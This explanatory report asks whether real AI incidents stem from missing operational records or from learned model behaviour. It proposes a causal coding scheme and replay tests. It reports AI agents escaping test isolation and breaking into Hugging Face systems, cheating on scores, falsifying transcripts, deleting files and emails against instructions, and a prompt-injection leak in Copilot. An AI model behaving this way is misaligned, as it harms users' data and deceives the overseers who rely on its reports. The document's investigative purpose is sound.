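# What Causes Real AI Incidents: Missing Operational Records or Model Behaviour

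## The question, and what is meant by records and model internals

An AI system in use consists of a trained model and the data, settings, software, permissions and people that put it to work. When the system causes harm, the cause can be in the model or in how it was operated. An operator may have run the wrong version of the model, trained it on data whose origin nobody wrote down, or changed a setting without recording the change. Or the operator may have done all of this correctly, and the model still caused harm because of what it had learned in training.

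Where safety researchers should put their effort depends partly on how much harm comes from missing records and how much from model behaviour. Much of that effort currently goes into the model. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network computes internally, and alignment researchers try to train it towards the right aims. Much of this work may have the wrong target if most real harm comes from untracked versions and unrecorded changes. But if most of it comes from learned behaviour, better logs would mainly help people describe the damage afterwards.

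Even a single incident can be hard to classify. In December 2025, an interruption hit Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending. The Financial Times, as summarised in The Standard's *Amazon's cloud unit was hit by at least two outages*, reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours and was caused by Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. Engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon replied that the cause was "misconfigured access controls", not AI, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. A spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *AWS adds safeguards, denies AI agent caused outage* added that an engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected. These accounts are compatible, because if the newspaper's sources are right about the deletion, either a role with fewer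 permissions or an agent that proposed a smaller change would have prevented it.

### The parts of a deployed system, and the record of each

A shop might use an AI agent to answer customers. The agent's model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which training has set and which stay the same from one request to the next. When a customer writes in, the software around the model, called the harness, sends the model the customer's message along with the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt) and any data the task needs, such as the customer's order history. The model returns text. If the text contains a request for an action, such as a refund, the harness checks that the agent has permission, carries out the action and sends the result back to the model for the next step. The settings for these calls include the model version and the "temperature", which controls how much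 randomness is allowed in the model's answers.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, listed the information an investigator would need in order to find out which part went wrong. Regrouped by part, the main items look like this:

| Part | What it contributes | Record of its state | Who is likely to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Behaviour fixed by training | Exact version; change log of training data, feedback and methods | Developer |
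| Data | What the model learned from, and what it reads while working | History of the training set; log of the documents, web pages and tool results that reached the model | Developer for the first, operator for the second |
| Settings and system prompt | Standing instructions and parameters | Version, temperature and random seed; text of the prompt and its changes | Whoever runs the service |
| Harness | Tools, filters, execution of actions | Code change log; inputs and outputs of each component | Whoever runs the service |
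| Permissions | Which accounts and actions are open to the agent | Access settings; which credentials the agent had, and how it got them | Operator, sometimes only the user |
| User | The request, and any approvals | Log of user prompts; the user's own account settings | Operator and user |

An *operational record* is stored information, like that in the third column, about which model version, data, settings, instructions and permissions were in use, and who changed them. *Provenance* is the documented origin and history of a model or dataset, including the right to use it.

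*Unsolved Problems in MLOps*, an article by two reliability engineers, Murphy and Underwood, on running machine-learning models in production, says that version tracking was solved long ago for ordinary software but is still a mess for models. They define proper versioning as being able to identify the data a model was trained on, any later adjustments, the resulting model, and the filters and system prompt around it. The service called "GPT-4o" that answers a question at 16:18 may not be the same system at 18:16, because the provider may have shipped new weights, edited the system prompt or added safety controls in between, and most customers have no easy way to tell. Murphy and Underwood also think that most organisations track their training data too carelessly and that almost none has automated the tracking. They base this on their experience as practitioners and give no count, though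 they do cite a 2024 survey in which half of the practitioners who responded did not monitor their model's performance in production.

Some gaps in the records are deliberate. Ezell and colleagues report that, as of 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI both offered approved customers agreements to store nothing by default. There are good privacy reasons for this, but an investigator who starts more than two months after an incident may find few records left. The model's developer can also hold records that the company where the incident happened cannot access.

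### What counts as an AI incident

An *AI incident* is an event that implicates an AI system in harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. This is close to the definition used by the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported cases. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) explain that editors can judge whether a system is implicated by asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. The system need not be the sole or main cause. The database also records allegations, and its editors do not rule on whether each is true.

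The OECD, whose definitions many policymakers have adopted, uses a narrower definition. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) limits "AI incident" to events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly causes actual harm. The harm may be to health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and certain legal protections, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly have led to such harm, including a near miss, is an "AI hazard".

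Suppose a robot starts to swing dangerously and a worker cuts the power in time. Atherton and McGregor would count this as an incident, specifically a near harm, because something outside the system prevented the injury. If the robot had detected the fault and shut itself down, they would usually leave it out. The OECD would call the first case a hazard, not an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition as of July 2025, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) still describes one group of definitions that requires realised harm and another that includes potential harm. The EU's AI Act mostly belongs to the first group. Under California's SB 53, by contrast, a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring can trigger a report before anyone is harmed, if the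 deception happens outside tests designed to elicit it and materially raises catastrophic risk.

*Realised harm*, meaning harm that happened to a real party, is safer to count, though public reports do not always show whether it occurred. In an early round of coding, the AI Incident Database listed 41 incidents as harm caused, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear or unknown.

These boundaries affect the answer to the main question before anyone looks at causes. Atherton and McGregor exclude some operational failures, such as routine downtime, or a leak of employee data from a company's AI programme if ordinary access controls were to blame and no AI component caused it. They also exclude benchmark failures and proof-of-concept attacks, which removes a lot of bad model behaviour. By contrast, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, combines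 24 incidents from public sources with cases in which models cheated on METR's own tests. METR picked those cases for interest from more than 100 solutions that evaluators judged to be cheating. Model behaviour will make up a high share of that list because METR set out to collect it.

### Three views of where the fault lies

Engineers who keep AI services running commonly think that the model usually gets blamed for failures that began elsewhere. The bluntest statement of this view is Vardhan (2026), *Why Most AI Failures Are Systems Failures, Not Model Failures*, an article on the website of the IEEE Computer Society, a professional body for computing, which notes that the opinions are the author's own. Vardhan holds that the majority of real-world failures start in data pipelines, in the logic that routes requests between model versions, in infrastructure or in operating procedures, while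 the model performs exactly as designed. These mechanisms are real and familiar. For example, an upstream team changes a data format, the model's inputs silently go wrong, and its predictions degrade. But to support the claim that such failures are the majority, Vardhan cites unnamed "post-incident analyses across the industry" and gives no counts. The article also proposes that reliability equals model quality multiplied by system integrity. This is reasonable, but the formula doesn't show which of the two is more often low.

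A narrower version of this opinion concerns records alone. *Why Most AI Incidents Are Evidence Failures, Not Model Failures*, an article on the research repository Zenodo, draws on cases in the OECD's incident monitor to argue that many incidents escalate because institutions cannot reconstruct what an AI system told someone, when, and in what terms. *Aligning the model was never going to govern it*, an opinion piece in The Next Web, similarly argues that alignment training shapes a disposition in the weights, whereas governance needs an auditable record of who used which model, on what data and under whose policy. Despite its title, the Zenodo article is weak support for the claim that missing records cause most harm. Its abstract disclaims any assessment of causality, and its thesis concerns what happens once scrutiny begins. A bank that cannot show what its chatbot told a customer has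 a serious problem, but the missing record may not have caused the customer's loss.

Alignment researchers look first at what the model has learned. Researchers at Anthropic, in a paper discussed in Tech Policy Press' *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, asked whether advanced systems will fail by coherently pursuing wrong goals or by behaving unpredictably, as a "hot mess". They expect more unpredictable failures as tasks get harder. Both kinds of failure originate in the model. The best recent example supporting this view is from July 2026, when OpenAI models under internal security testing got around their isolation and broke into systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names four patterns of misaligned behaviour that contributed, including cheating to obtain a high score and persisting at tasks that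 looked impossible. OpenAI also found that some of this behaviour had become more frequent during a training run. No human had directed the break-in, and complete records of versions and settings would not have removed the behaviour the models had learned.

OpenAI's account also gives some support to the view that the two sources cannot be separated. The company had not extended the safeguards of its public products to these tests. When it later measured the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure on the same kind of task, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold under the production harness and system prompt. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports a similar effect on ordinary performance. Across six benchmarks, the best harness depended on the model and the task, so explaining a failure requires examining the model, the harness and their pairing. Ezell and colleagues treat an agent's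 errors of understanding or decision as the causes closest to the harm, but trace those errors to earlier design choices and circumstances. In *V&V takes on OpenAI's long-horizon incidents*, a verification engineer attributes a different OpenAI failure to both the model and the company's process. The model disobeyed its instructions, but existing evaluations had also missed the problem, and the public report never traced it back to the written requirement that the model had broken.

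The evidence suggests that one incident often has causes of both kinds and that removing either might have prevented it, so any estimate has to allow the shares to add up to more than 100%. It does not support the stronger claim that the two kinds "cannot be separated", which, taken strictly, would make the question meaningless. OpenAI's later test showed one way to separate them, by changing the harness and prompt and measuring the difference.

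### Record failures are a subset of operational failures

A *model-internal cause* is a behaviour that comes from the model's training and persists when the system around the model works as intended. An *operational failure* is any fault in how the system is run, outside the trained model itself. A *record failure* is an operational failure in which an operational record was missing, wrong or not consulted, and this contributed to the harm.

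Operational failures and record failures are easy to confuse. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and acknowledged that someone had got around its review process. By the company's own account, then, this was an operational failure, because nobody enforced the review. It is doubtful that it was also a record failure, since the statement that VentureBeat printed in *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* put the change at about 3:15 in the morning, which suggests that a log of it survived. The Amazon outage is less clear. "Broader permissions than expected" means that someone's belief about the role differed from its actual settings. A wrong or unread record could explain that, but so could an engineer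 who never thought about the permissions, and Amazon's statement does not show which it was.

An incident can also involve both a record failure and a model-internal cause. If a developer trains a model on data of unknown origin and the model learns something harmful from it, the missing provenance and the learned behaviour both contribute to the resulting incident.

Most published figures count faults outside the model without separating out those that involve records. Suppose, for illustration, that 70 of 100 incidents involved an operational failure, and that a record was missing, wrong or unread in 20 of those 70. Better records could then have prevented at most 20 incidents, even though a headline attributing 70% to "systems" would be true. The model's share is not necessarily 30, because learned behaviour may also have contributed to many of the 70, and some of the other 30 may involve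 no fault in the model. For example, Atherton and McGregor count a scam with a faked video as an incident even if the tool that made the video worked as designed.

Missing records also make it harder to count how often each cause occurs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a verdict of "unresolved" when the evidence fits more than one plausible cause, with a note of which missing observation would have settled the question. This is sound practice for a single case, but across many cases the operators with the worst records will have the most unresolved verdicts. A tally that leaves those verdicts out will probably understate how often bad records caused the harm.

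## How to classify the cause of an incident

To estimate how much harm comes from missing records, someone has to read incident reports and assign causes to each. The existing classification schemes were not designed to identify missing records as a cause. Sidhu and colleagues survey the main ones. The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy, one of several that the AI Incident Database hosts, covers what a system was for, which technique it used and which technical failure made it misbehave. A causal taxonomy from MIT covers whether a person or an AI acted, whether the act was intentional, and when it happened. One engineer might load an outdated model because nobody recorded which version was current, while another might load the right model but give it too many permissions. The MIT taxonomy would probably classify both as accidental acts by a person after deployment.

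This scheme has five classes of cause: record failure, other operational failure, model-internal cause, human misuse or attack, and unknown. An incident can belong to several of the first four at once.

### A test for each class

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), which investigates transport accidents, has a definition that carries over well. In the ATSB's *Investigation report terminology*, a contributing factor is one without which the accident would probably not have happened, its consequences would probably have been less serious, or another contributing factor would probably not have arisen. "Probably" means a likelihood of at least 66%. Investigators check that the factor existed, and also that it had an influence. Applied to AI incidents, this gives the following tests:

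| Class | Would the harm have happened if this had been right? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Record failure | Suppose a correct record of the version, data, settings, instructions or permissions had existed, and whoever needed it had read it. Would the harm probably have been absent or smaller? | An operator runs an outdated model because nobody noted which version was current |
| Other operational failure | Suppose the harness, monitoring, permissions and human review had worked as good practice requires, with the records unchanged. Would the harm probably have been absent or smaller? | A filter that should stop deletions lets one through |
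| Model-internal cause | Suppose the model had behaved as it should. Would the harm probably have been absent or smaller? And does the bad behaviour persist when everything around the model works as intended? | An agent disobeys an instruction that it can read |
| Human misuse or attack | Suppose nobody had tried to do harm with the system or to subvert it. Would the harm probably have been absent or smaller? | An attacker hides commands in a web page that an agent reads |
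| Unknown | No test gives a yes, and the evidence leaves at least one undecided | The operator has deleted the logs |

The coder should ask what a competent operator or developer could reasonably have done at the time. This is a more useful standard than perfection, because a perfect harness would block every harmful action and a perfect model would never attempt one, so nearly every agent incident would have both an operational and a model-internal cause. For records, the standard should be the version tracking used in conventional software, not the weaker practice that Murphy and Underwood see among AI operators. The coder should also write down the specific correction (which record, who or what would have read it, and when), because "better documentation" is too vague to test.

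The answer to each of the first four tests is yes, no or undecided. The ATSB groups undecided factors with those that probably did not contribute, under "other factor that increased risk", and warns readers that a factor in this category may still have contributed. This is fine for a written investigation, but for a count it is better to keep "undecided" separate from "no", because the undecided cases show how much the total could change.

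The 66% threshold also affects the count, because a stricter standard of proof moves more doubtful cases into "undecided". A summary of the ATSB's *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* acknowledges concerns about the 66% standard. Counting incidents once at 66% and once at "more likely than not" would show how much the threshold changes the results.

### What a missing record did

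A missing record can let harm start, let it continue, or only prevent people from explaining it afterwards. If an operator runs the wrong model because nobody recorded which one to use, the missing record let the harm start. If engineers ship a faulty change that no record would have prevented, but take four days to find it because nobody logged it, the missing record let the harm continue. If logs expire a month after the harm has ended, their loss affects only the investigation.

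A gap in the records counts as a record failure if it let harm start or continue, because a correct record would have prevented or reduced that harm. A gap that only prevents people from explaining the incident belongs in a separate field, since it affects how sure the coder can be about every other class. However, an operator who cannot explain an incident may not be able to prevent the next one. If the same fault causes harm again, the gap may have let the second harm start, and the coder should count it as a record failure for the later incident.

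The number of incidents attributed to missing records can change several times over depending on which gaps a coder counts. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) analysed 150 production incidents in systems that combine several AI components. Two of its failure modes, stale search indexes and changes to tools' data formats, look most like changes in one part of a system that were not communicated to another. Together they make up 16% of the incidents. But 51% of the incidents were silent, meaning that the system kept passing its health checks while its output was wrong. Silent failures took 4.2 days to detect on average, against 12 minutes for crashes. A coder who counts gaps that let harm continue has to consider all the silent failures, although a change log would have shortened only some of them.

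Counting gaps in records that only prevent an incident from being explained would again raise the share of incidents attributed to missing records in most collections. It could hardly raise the share in this collection, because Paul and Nandy included only incidents with a documented root cause.

### A search index that no longer matched its queries

One of Paul and Nandy's cases comes from a company whose model answered questions using documents that a search step had found. This kind of search relies on embeddings. An embedding model turns each document into a long list of numbers, and the company stores these lists in an index. When a user asks a question, a query encoder turns the question into a list of the same kind. The search then returns the documents whose lists point in the most similar direction, measured by cosine similarity:

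$$\cos\theta = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}$$

Here $q$ is the list for the question and $d$ is the list for a document. A value of 1 means the two point the same way. The comparison is meaningful only if the encoder and the index use compatible models.

A scheduled job rebuilt the index with a newer embedding model, but the query encoder still used the old one. Average similarity fell from 0.78 to 0.41. The search still returned its usual number of documents, but they were irrelevant, and the model wrote fluent answers from them for nine days, until a user complained.

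This incident was probably a record failure. If the job had stored the embedding model's name with the index, and the query service had compared that name with its own model, the service would have detected the mismatch before giving a wrong answer. Paul and Nandy do not describe the company's records, so the name may have been in the job's configuration. The incident would still be a record failure in that case, because the class covers records that nobody consulted as well as records that nobody kept. It would not be one if the engineers had known about the switch and made a mistake in the update, but this is less likely because Paul and Nandy describe the switch as silent.

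The answer for "other operational failure" is also yes. In separate experiments, Paul and Nandy added a check between the search and the model to raise an alarm when average similarity fell below 0.62. The faulty index scored well below that, so a similar check would probably have caught the problem on the first day, even without a version record.

It is less clear whether to count the model as a cause. Users would have received fewer wrong answers if it had reported that the documents did not answer the question. But the wrong answers would have stopped once the encoder matched the index. This does not meet the definition of a model-internal cause, because the behaviour did not persist when the system around the model worked as intended. Someone studying why models answer confidently from bad evidence could reasonably want a list of such cases, and the coder can note them without counting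 them.

### An instruction the agent could still read

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of AI agents, mostly coding agents, misusing their access to files. In 38 of these, the model ignored the user's explicit instruction. One agent wrote that it gets focused on the problem and will "skip the step of checking the rules".

The cause of an incident is model-internal if a clear instruction was still in the agent's context (the text the model can see when it chooses its next step) and the model disobeys it again when someone reruns the task with everything else in order. In such a case, the harness had delivered a correct record of the instruction, and the harm would not have happened if the model had obeyed it. The agent's own explanation adds little evidence about the cause, because the model composes it afterwards in the same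 way as any other text.

The incident may need a second label. If the user had also denied the agent permission to delete files and the harness failed to enforce that restriction, the incident also involved an operational failure. If nobody had set a limit, the coder has to judge whether good practice called for one.

The hardest part is often establishing that the agent could still see the instruction when it acted. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on simulated office and infrastructure tasks in which a forbidden action was available but a permitted route also led to the goal. No agent took the forbidden action in 250 runs with the original limits in view. This seems at odds with 38 public reports of agents ignoring instructions. Scale may be part of the explanation, because a true violation rate of about 1% could still produce no violations in 250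 runs, and coding agents have millions of users. Real instructions are also messier than those in a simulation. But some of the 38 users may have blamed disobedience when the agent could no longer see what they had written.

### An instruction that had dropped out of the context

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session approaches the limit, the harness usually prompts the model to summarise the work so far, discards the old text and continues from the summary, a process called compaction. The summary can leave out a rule from the old text.

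That seems to have happened to Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment, in February 2026. Yue asked OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". According to Yue's account, reproduced in Willison (2026), the approach had worked on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent lost the instruction and began deleting emails. A screenshot shows Yue telling it to stop several times within a few minutes while it carried on. Yue finally ran to the computer hosting the agent.

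Two incident databases describe the cause of the deletion of Yue's emails differently. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), which carries an AI-generated summary, describes the agent as ignoring a critical safety rule. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) follows Yue's account that the agent lost the instruction during compaction. Someone classifying the incident would probably choose a model-internal cause after reading only the OECD entry, but an operational failure after reading only the other.

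Experimental evidence favours the operational reading, at least for the first deletions. Ying and colleagues ran the same models on the same tasks with the full instructions in context, a summary that kept the limits, or a summary that left them out. Agents crossed the limit in 87% of runs when the summary left it out, and in 0% of runs in the other two conditions. The experimenters removed the limits on purpose and made sure that a forbidden action was available, so the 87% does not estimate the rate in ordinary use. But it is good evidence that the missing text, more than a general unwillingness to obey, produced the violations.

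It is less clear whether the harness or the model is to blame for the missing text. Zhong and colleagues found 28 reports in which compaction had removed an instruction. They classified these as model-caused, but wrote that a better model alone could not solve the problem. That is probably too strong, since the model usually writes the summary. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested agents that had to rebuild a program under three anti-cheating rules. About one of the three rules was missing after the first compaction, and about two after the tenth. Some models dropped far more than others, so a model that summarises better would help.

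Salle and colleagues also looked at summaries of real user sessions. Instructions about how to work and what not to touch disappeared about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can often recover the state of its work by rereading its files, but a prohibition may exist only in the conversation.

Cases like Yue's should count as other operational failures, because a harness that copied the user's prohibitions word for word into the new context would probably have prevented the harm. If the model wrote the summary and left out a rule it should have kept, the incident also has a model-internal cause, although the behaviour to fix is careless summarising rather than disobedience. These cases are not record failures, because the chat history still contained the instruction. It was missing from the model's working context, which the harness manages. Someone could argue that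 the harness failed to consult a record, so it makes sense to flag these cases and let readers reclassify them.

Parts of Yue's case are still undecided. The model ignored instructions in its context only if the stop messages reached it while it was working, and the harness may have held them back until the task was finished. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction that could be found in the agent's files, but was unsure whether one remained. If one did and it contributed to the incident, that would be a record failure, because nobody knew which standing instructions were in force.

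### One label or several

Single-label coding assigns each incident one cause, while multi-label coding assigns it every cause that contributed. Single labels produce shares that add up to 100%, but they require a rule for choosing among causes, and that rule can determine the result.

*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorts failures in a service that runs models into four categories of root cause. When several factors contributed, the reviewers chose the one that appeared first in the incident summary, so the classification depends partly on the order in which the summary was written. Under this rule, reviewers would attribute the re-indexing case to a record failure if its summary began with the switched model, but to monitoring if it began with the nine days of unnoticed errors.

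Zhong and colleagues let causes overlap. They found the model to be a cause in 168 of their 290 reports, the harness in 218 and the user's review of the agent's actions in 105. If a coder had to pick one cause for each report and always chose the harness where it had contributed, the model could have at most the remaining 72 reports, or 25%. If the coder always chose the model first, it would have 168, or 58%. (The set includes 83 reports of weaknesses that had not led to demonstrated harm, so neither figure is a share of real incidents.)

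In multi-label coding, coders can assign labels too freely. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which classifies responses to incidents rather than their causes, allows at most five labels per record. A limit would do little with only four causes to choose from. Requiring coders to name the specific correction behind every yes helps more. Having two people code each incident separately also helps. Paul and Nandy's two coders reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They did so after two rounds of reconciling their codes, so coders who had not discussed the cases would probably agree less.

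A single label discards the other causes, so the separate answers can't be recovered from it. Anyone who keeps the separate answers can still produce a single-label figure later by stating an order of precedence.

### The objection that accidents have no root cause

Regulators often ask for the root cause of an incident. Ezell and colleagues quote the third draft of the EU AI Act's Code of Practice, which would have companies report "a root cause analysis" of serious incidents. Many people who study accidents think asking for a root cause is a mistake, and their objection could apply to any attempt to count causes.

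The psychologist James Reason compared a system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. As *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* explains, each barrier has holes that open and close, and a hazard gets through only when the holes in all the barriers line up. The physician Richard Cook goes further in *How Complex Systems Fail*, arguing that every accident has several contributors, none sufficient alone, and that naming one of them as the root cause reflects a social need to assign blame. The 2012 blog post *each necessary but only jointly sufficient* applies this argument to web outages and adds that engineers who find failure uncomfortable will want to finish the investigation quickly, which encourages simple answers.

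In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), MIT engineer Nancy Leveson argues that the choice of a root cause depends on where the investigator stops. Her example is the 1995 crash of an American Airlines jet near Cali, Colombia. The pilot typed "R" into the flight computer to select a radio beacon called Rozo, but "R" selected a different beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations for this step, including that the pilot did not check the effect on the route and that the printed chart identified Rozo as "R" while the computer required the full name. Each explanation is enough to account for the turn, so an investigator could blame the pilot's error or the mismatch between the chart and the computer, depending on which they were looking for.

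An accident can also happen when no component breaks. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes the 2014 explosion of a reactor at Shell's Moerdijk plant in the Netherlands. The pressure relief valves and the automatic protection system worked as designed. Staff believed that the catalyst could not react with ethylbenzene, the liquid that warmed the reactor. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. In the re-indexing case, too, one part changed while everything else relied on how it used to be. Similar incidents had occurred at other Shell sites, and Leveson asks whether that information was missing from Shell's safety system or whether the designers at Moerdijk never checked it. Either would be a record failure, but so many other decisions contributed that calling it the root cause would be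 misleading.

These are good arguments against single-label coding, but they are much weaker against counting contributing causes. Cook holds that each contributor is necessary for the accident. If so, removing any one of them would have prevented it, which is essentially the ATSB's test. Researchers can therefore ask how many incidents better version records would have prevented, and how many a more obedient model would have prevented. They can compare the answers without deciding which cause was the real one or giving each cause a percentage share of any one accident. Johnson and Holloway did something close to this in *'Systemic Failures' and 'Human Error' in Canadian TSB Aviation Reports*, where they compared how often different primary and contributory causes appeared in accident reports.

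The test can fail when either of two faults would have been enough to cause the harm. Suppose compaction removes a prohibition that the model would have ignored anyway. Restoring the text would not prevent the harm, and neither would using a more obedient model that never sees the text. The test therefore gives a negative result for each fault, although fixing both would have prevented the harm. If no single correction prevents the harm, the coder should try pairs of corrections, ideally with replay tests, which rerun the system in its recorded state and change one element at a time.

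A more serious difficulty is that preventing one cause may only delay the accident. Leveson quotes the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who thought that in a system under constant pressure to cut costs, another cause would probably trigger the accident later. At the chemical plant in Bhopal in 1984, a worker left out a safety disk when washing pipes. But the company had also turned off refrigeration, put off maintenance and cut staff, and a similar leak had occurred the year before. Using the disk might only have delayed the disaster.

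For this reason, coders should separate the event that triggered an incident from the lasting conditions that allowed it. Google's postmortems similarly record triggers and root causes in separate fields. *Results of Postmortem Analysis* reports that new software releases triggered 37% of Google's outages from 2010 to 2017, and configuration changes triggered another 31%. Most outages therefore began with a change, but the figures don't measure how many involved a missing record of it. In the re-indexing case, the scheduled job was the trigger and the lack of a version check was the lasting condition. A check would also have caught the next mismatch, whatever caused it, so the lasting condition is the better thing to count when estimating what records could prevent. Even then, the number of past incidents a correction would have stopped probably overestimates the number it will prevent.

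Cook's warning about hindsight applies to all of these tests. People who know how an accident ended tend to think its warning signs were obvious, and for almost any accident someone can imagine a record that would have prevented it. Coders can reduce this bias by setting the standard of good practice before they read the cases, and by answering no when nobody had a reason to keep the only record that would have helped.

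## How to trace one incident to its cause

Suppose a shop's AI customer-service agent pays a refund that it should have refused. An investigator classifying the incident wants to know whether a different prompt, permission or model would probably have prevented it. The most direct way to find out is a replay test, which runs the system again with one of these changed. Most of the work is in establishing exactly what to run before the first test.

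### Preserving the logs and rebuilding the system

The investigator should begin by turning off automatic deletion and copying the logs. This conflicts with the repair, because engineers who want to stop the wrong refunds will restore an old prompt or restart the service, and may overwrite the state that caused them.

An agent's logs need a further check if the agent could tamper with them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on about 1,300 transcripts from the agents involved in the Hugging Face break-in. In roughly 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, agents had falsified parts to make it look as if they had run a different command. The falsification was small in scale and was aimed at the test's scoring system, not later investigators, but it is a good reason to compare an agent's transcript with logs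 the agent could not alter, such as those of the server it contacted.

The investigator then establishes which model version and settings were in use, recording the provider's exact identifier for the model because one product name can cover several systems. The intended settings matter just as much, because without a record of the prompt the shop approved, the investigator has nothing to compare the deployed prompt with.

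The input is everything in the model's context when it acted. In Summer Yue's case, the chat history contained the instruction to wait, but the model's context apparently did not. A replay from the chat history would have used the wrong input, and the agent would probably have behaved well. Agents also respond to the state of their tools, so Ezell and colleagues recommend storing details such as what was in a shopping cart before, during and after the agent used it. The replay should use copies of the tools, because each run with the real ones may repeat actions such as paying a refund.

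### Deciding which elements to change

An agent has too many parts to vary all of them, so the investigator needs some hypotheses. The framework in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* is a way of generating them. Ezell and colleagues borrowed the approach from human-factors research, such as an aviation scheme that traces a pilot's unsafe act back through the conditions and supervision behind it to the organisation. They sort the factors behind an agent's failure into three classes, which only partly match the causes that this report counts:

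| Class of factor | What it covers | Example | Cause it would count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Training data, feedback and learning methods | Users reward agreeable answers, and the model learns to flatter | Model-internal |
| System | System prompt and scaffolding (the harness) | A security scanner misses a malicious instruction | Operational, perhaps also a record failure |
| Contextual | Task definition, tools and information | A rate limit blocks the order history, so the agent gives generic advice | Operational, an attack, or neither |
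| Cognitive error | Observation, understanding, decision-making and action | A coding agent overlooks existing code and writes it again | Undecided until someone tests it |

"System factor" covers both learned behaviour and the software around the model. Incidents therefore have to be counted by subclass, rather than just by the three top-level classes, to show how much harm came from the model.

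A cognitive error is a visible flaw in what the agent did. The term does not imply a human-like mind or specify where the flaw came from. For example, a coding agent may fail to fix a bug because it misread an error message, or because the harness did not pass it the whole message. To tell which happened, the investigator needs the inputs and outputs of each component separately.

Ezell and colleagues group the necessary information into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. They say every incident report should include the model version, any settings that are not sensitive, a description of the tools, and a redacted log. The company should keep the full logs and change history in case an investigator asks for them. For severe incidents, investigators may also need access to the same version of the model in the same runtime environment.

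EchoLeak, a weakness that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how much an investigator can learn without these records. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could tell that the harness had neither filtered out the instructions nor stopped the data from leaving. They could not tell whether the model had mistaken the instructions for the user's or had recognised that they weren't and followed them anyway. These faults would need different fixes, and only the logs and the model's reasoning could help to tell them apart.

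### A replay test with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. The shop meant to run its agent at a low temperature with a system prompt that set a refund limit. On the day of the incident, the agent ran at a higher temperature with an older prompt that had no limit. An investigator gives the same model the same customer message 100 times under each combination of prompt and temperature and counts the wrong refunds.

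| Prompt | Temperature | Wrong refunds in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed | Deployed | 40 |
| Intended | Deployed | 5 |
| Deployed | Intended | 38 |
| Intended | Intended | 4 |

The share of failures that the settings account for is the fall in the failure rate divided by the original rate:

$$\frac{0.40 - 0.04}{0.40} = 0.90$$

The settings therefore account for 90% of the failures. Even if every run that fails under the intended settings would also have failed under the deployed ones, only 4 of the 40 failures would have happened anyway. So the probability that the intended settings would have prevented the refund that started the investigation is at least 90%, well above the ATSB's threshold of 66%.

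With 100 runs per row, the 95% confidence interval for the 90% figure is about 73% to 96%. Twenty runs per row would not be enough. With 8 failures under one group of settings and 1 under the other, the interval would be roughly 10% to 98%.

The middle rows show that the prompt caused nearly all the damage. The difference between 38 and 40 could easily be due to chance. Changing one element at a time can miss causes that work only in combination. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues quote OpenAI's explanation that several changes "had looked beneficial individually" but may have caused the problem together. An investigator who suspects a combined cause should test combinations of changes as well.

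The model may have contributed to more than the remaining 10% of failures. The 4 failures under the intended settings point to a cause inside the model, because the behaviour persists when everything else is right. But a more cautious model might also have refused most of the other 36 refunds, even with the wrong prompt. OpenAI's test after the Hugging Face break-in, in which attacks fell more than a hundredfold, shows the same overlap. By the same formula, the missing safeguards account for over 99% of the attacks, yet Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that training may have reinforced some of the behaviour.

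The replay also doesn't show why the shop was running the old prompt. Only the change history or the engineer's account can show whether a missing record was the reason, so attributing 90% of the failures to settings doesn't mean that missing records caused 90% of them.

### Randomness, retired models and missing inputs

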